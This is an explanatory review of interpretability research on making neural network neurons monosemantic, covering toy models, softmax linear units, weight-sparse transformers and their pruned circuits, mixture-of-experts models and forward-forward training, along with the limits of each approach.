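Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) found in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* that some networks can have more monosemantic neurons without a higher loss. Their main task used 512 features, with about eight active at a time. A fixed random matrix compressed the features into 64 numbers, and a network with 1,024 ReLU neurons had to recover them. To test a neuron, they activated one feature at a time and divided the neuron's largest response by the sum of its responses to all 512. They called the neuron monosemantic if the result was above 0.999.

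Networks trained with different learning rates (the size of each training step) reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. In the best case, 503 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had a nearly monosemantic neuron. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features.

The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, which makes sense because the 64 inputs mix all the active features. Two random directions in 64 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.125, so seven unrelated features produce a false signal of about 0.2. A negative bias keeps the neuron at zero until its own feature produces a larger signal. Jermyn's team therefore started training with biases around −1 and let them drift towards zero until the neurons began to fire. This gave most features their own neuron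 at every learning rate and worked about as well as the best activation penalty they tried.

These results suggest that some polysemantic neurons are accidents of training, as Lecomte and colleagues also argue. But the network had twice as many neurons as features, while a language model probably has far more features than neurons. With 256 to 512 neurons, the more monosemantic networks had slightly higher losses. Adding neurons requires more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to offset this by removing connections at random, but removing even a modest number raised the loss significantly.

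It is still unclear whether monosemantic neurons generally help or hurt performance. The 2025 review *Unboxing the Black Box* cites one study in which making a model less monosemantic improved its performance and another in which more capable models were more monosemantic.

### The softmax linear unit

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function in language models with up to 50 billion parameters. An ordinary activation function treats each neuron separately. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, makes them compete:

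SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

Suppose a layer has four neurons and a feature contributes a vector of length 2. If the feature lies along one neuron's axis, SoLU turns (2, 0, 0, 0) into about (1.42, 0, 0, 0), which keeps 71 percent of its length. If the feature is spread evenly across all four neurons, SoLU turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which keeps 25 percent.

With SoLU alone, models performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller. Following SoLU with layer normalisation, which rescales the activations to a standard size, brought performance back to normal.

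The team then spent a minute or two on each of 60 neurons from every model, without knowing which kind of model a neuron came from. They called a neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35 percent to about 60 percent. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the share was 42 percent with SoLU and 33 percent without. This difference of about five neurons could be due to chance.

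The normalisation step may have restored performance partly by allowing superposition again. SoLU shrinks a feature that is spread over many neurons, but if no neuron is strongly active, normalisation enlarges it again. To look for such hidden features, one researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After normalisation, the neuron's weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. The sorting was informal and not blind, but the researcher thought the effect was too striking to be caused by bias.

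In a later note, Elhage and colleagues became more pessimistic about their measure of interpretability because it covers only a neuron's strongest activations. This is a particular problem for SoLU, which is designed to make large activations suppress small ones. The 25-point gain is good evidence that SoLU makes strong activations easier to understand, but weak evidence about the rest of a neuron's range.

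### Why rare activations are not enough

Bricken and colleagues later concluded that making activations sparse would not be enough to line neurons up with features. Even if only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, that neuron could still respond to several features.

Part of the reason is how language models are trained. The loss on each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. Suppose one feature means the next token is certainly "Kong", and another, equally common, means it is certainly "York". Without information about these features, the model gives "Kong" and "York" a probability of 1 in 1,000 each. It has one spare neuron, which can be on or off.

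If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the loss is 0 when that feature occurs and 6.9 when the second does. If the neuron fires for both, the model can give each token a probability of one half, and the loss is 0.69 in either case. The total loss for one occurrence of each feature is 6.9 with a monosemantic neuron and about 1.4 with a polysemantic one, so the polysemantic neuron is better even though it is rarely active. With squared error, which the toy networks used, the two arrangements would tie.

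This was one reason why Bricken's team turned to sparse autoencoders, which separate features after training.

### Transformers with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), made the weights sparse instead. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. They also limited activations, keeping about one in four.

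When most of a network's weights are zero, each neuron can read from and write to only a few axes of the residual stream, which makes it hard to spread a feature over many axes. Sparse weights also give the residual stream a privileged basis, because rotating its axes would turn most of the zeros into nonzero weights.

The team tested the models on 20 tasks with two possible next tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit for each task, they used a pruning method that learns which neurons, attention channels, and places where a block reads from or writes to a residual axis to keep. They held each removed part at its average value and looked for the smallest set of parts that kept the task loss at 0.15, or about 86 percent probability on the right token. They measured a circuit's size by the number of nonzero weights connecting its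 parts.

Sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on ordinary code. Removing a circuit from an otherwise intact model severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. Two neurons in the first MLP produce two signals. One indicates an opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. Across the whole training set, the axis that receives the copied signal is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones, and near zero elsewhere. The team chose this axis as a clear example, and some other parts of the circuit were less clean.

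Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention channel detects opening brackets, and its head averages this signal over all the preceding text. A second head then checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. If the model works this way, long nested lists should cause errors, because the average falls as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets make up 10 percent of a 20-token text but only 2 percent of a 100-token one. As predicted, the full model wrongly closed long nested lists with a single bracket. An extra opening bracket in an earlier comment also made it close a simple list with two.

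Even so, this circuit is less tidy than the one for quotation marks. The simple account covers six channels with 283 connections to the rest of the model, but leaves out 59 other channels and neurons with another 1,217 connections. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that in more complex tasks, concepts are often still spread over several parts of the model that also do other things.

### What sparse weights cost

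Setting more weights to zero while keeping the total number fixed made circuits smaller but the model less capable. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both. This is encouraging, but the models had at most about 15 million nonzero weights, and the team has not managed to go beyond tens of millions while keeping the circuits interpretable.

Sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks, but only about 60 trillion on irregular ones. Gao's team expects better software to reduce the gap but not close it, so developers are unlikely to train a leading model this way.

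They suggest using sparse models to study dense ones instead. In a preliminary test, they trained a sparse model together with linear maps that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote.

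### Whether pruning finds the model's own circuits

In 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than dense ones on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third, and the circuits looked interpretable. But four findings suggested that they did not show how the full model worked:

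1. Pruning could find a circuit for a nonsense task, which was to follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's with "when". About 30 parts were enough for over 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 parts for a similar loss when choosing between "he" and "she".
2. In the full model, an attention head looked back at the name to choose a pronoun. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every token. This still worked because the remaining parts responded almost only to names.
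3. Some parts changed their meaning. One distinguished questions from statements in the pruned circuit but not in the full model.
4. Some circuits failed on new sentences that the full model could handle. In the training sentences, a man and a woman appeared together, and the correct pronoun referred to the first person. Many circuits instead chose the pronoun that did not fit the second person, which gives the wrong answer when both people have the same gender. The full model was right about 81 percent of the time in such cases.

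The nonsense task is probably the most worrying result, because it shows that pruning can build a behaviour out of parts that the model does not normally use that way. But the replication replaced pruned parts with zeros, while Gao's team replaced them with their averages. Zeroing gave smaller circuits, though the researcher later thought that averaging might have given more faithful ones. The criticism also applies only to the pruning method, not to training with sparse weights.

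Gao's team had already written that their circuits were not fully faithful and did not pass causal scrubbing. Removing a circuit from the full model shows that its parts matter there, but not that they do the same job as in the pruned model. The bracket predictions are better evidence that they do, because the team derived them from the circuit and they held in the full model.

Normalisation is one likely reason that pruning can produce misleadingly small circuits. Removing most of the model makes the residual stream smaller, so the last normalisation step scales up what is left and turns a weak push towards the right token into a strong one. When the researcher fixed the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger. They also handled new sentences better in one model but worse in another, so this did not fully solve the problem. In the discussion that followed, another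 researcher suggested removing random or adversarially chosen subsets of the supposedly unnecessary parts, so that a circuit could no longer depend on removing exactly those parts whose effects cancel out.

### More neurons for the same computation

Mixture-of-experts models avoid much of the computation that extra neurons would add, because a small network called a router selects the few blocks, or experts, that run for each token.

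Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this design on the toy task of storing and recovering features. Features in different experts can't interfere with each other if only one expert runs at a time. With 100 features and a total of 20 dimensions, models with more experts had less superposition. The dense model still had a lower loss, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. The hidden layers had no activation function and therefore no privileged basis, so the results don't show whether features line up with neurons.

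Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested individual neurons in 12 language models. For each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech or elements of LaTeX code, they looked for the neuron that best detected it. Neurons in experts detected concepts better than neurons in dense models, and the advantage was larger in models that ran a smaller share of their experts. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters on each token, also outperformed a 7-billion-parameter dense model from the same family, so total parameter count doesn't explain the difference.

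The comparison favoured the experts, however. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, then reported the best expert for each concept. If a model runs one in 16 of its experts on each token, a sample of 5,000 tokens leaves an average of about 300 per expert, with only about 80 for testing. Choosing the best of many experts on such small samples tends to inflate the score. The router can also make the test too easy. If 95 percent of an expert's tokens contain the concept, a detector that labels every token as containing it gets an F1 score, the measure they used, of 0.97 out of 1.

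Some of this advantage is real, because a neuron that would respond to both LaTeX and French causes no confusion if its expert never receives French. But Shabalin and Piotrowski used ordinary text in their test on two-word phrases and still found mostly mixed neurons in a mixture-of-experts model. The design probably reduces mixing without coming close to removing it.

*Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) took the idea further by making each expert a single neuron. The router picks eight neurons at a time from a large pool, and the model adds up their outputs, weighted by the router's scores. The neurons have no activation function, and adding one made the model worse. With the same amount of compute, these models predicted text better than ordinary transformers, at least in small training runs. In a model trained on children's stories, the router picked similar groups of neurons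 for different characters' names, and related groups for pronouns. Schug studied these groups rather than single neurons, so whether each neuron has one meaning is still unclear.

### Training each layer separately

In *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) train networks with a forward-forward method and no sparsity penalty. Networks normally learn by backpropagation, which passes error information back from the output through every layer. In a forward-forward method, each layer instead learns by itself to be active for one kind of input and quiet for another.

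Tang's team divided the neurons into groups, one for each broad category of image. Each group learned to respond strongly to the sum of two images from its own category, and weakly when one of the two came from another category. This is meant to make a group for dogs respond to what different dogs have in common. The team mainly used this method to train three new layers on the output of CLIP, an existing model of images and text. In their examples, a neuron in the first layer responded to eggnog, one in the second to things that fasten, such as padlocks and chains, and one in the third to water in the background.

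Tang and colleagues used language models to check each neuron's description against the 20 images that activated it most strongly, and the descriptions fitted about 83 percent of those images. But they had selected neurons whose top images resembled one another, so the score doesn't show how common such neurons are. It also doesn't show what the neurons do at weaker activations. The method adds new neurons to CLIP instead of making its existing ones easier to interpret. When the team used it to train whole networks, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, was 75.8 percent, compared with 87.9 percent for backpropagation.
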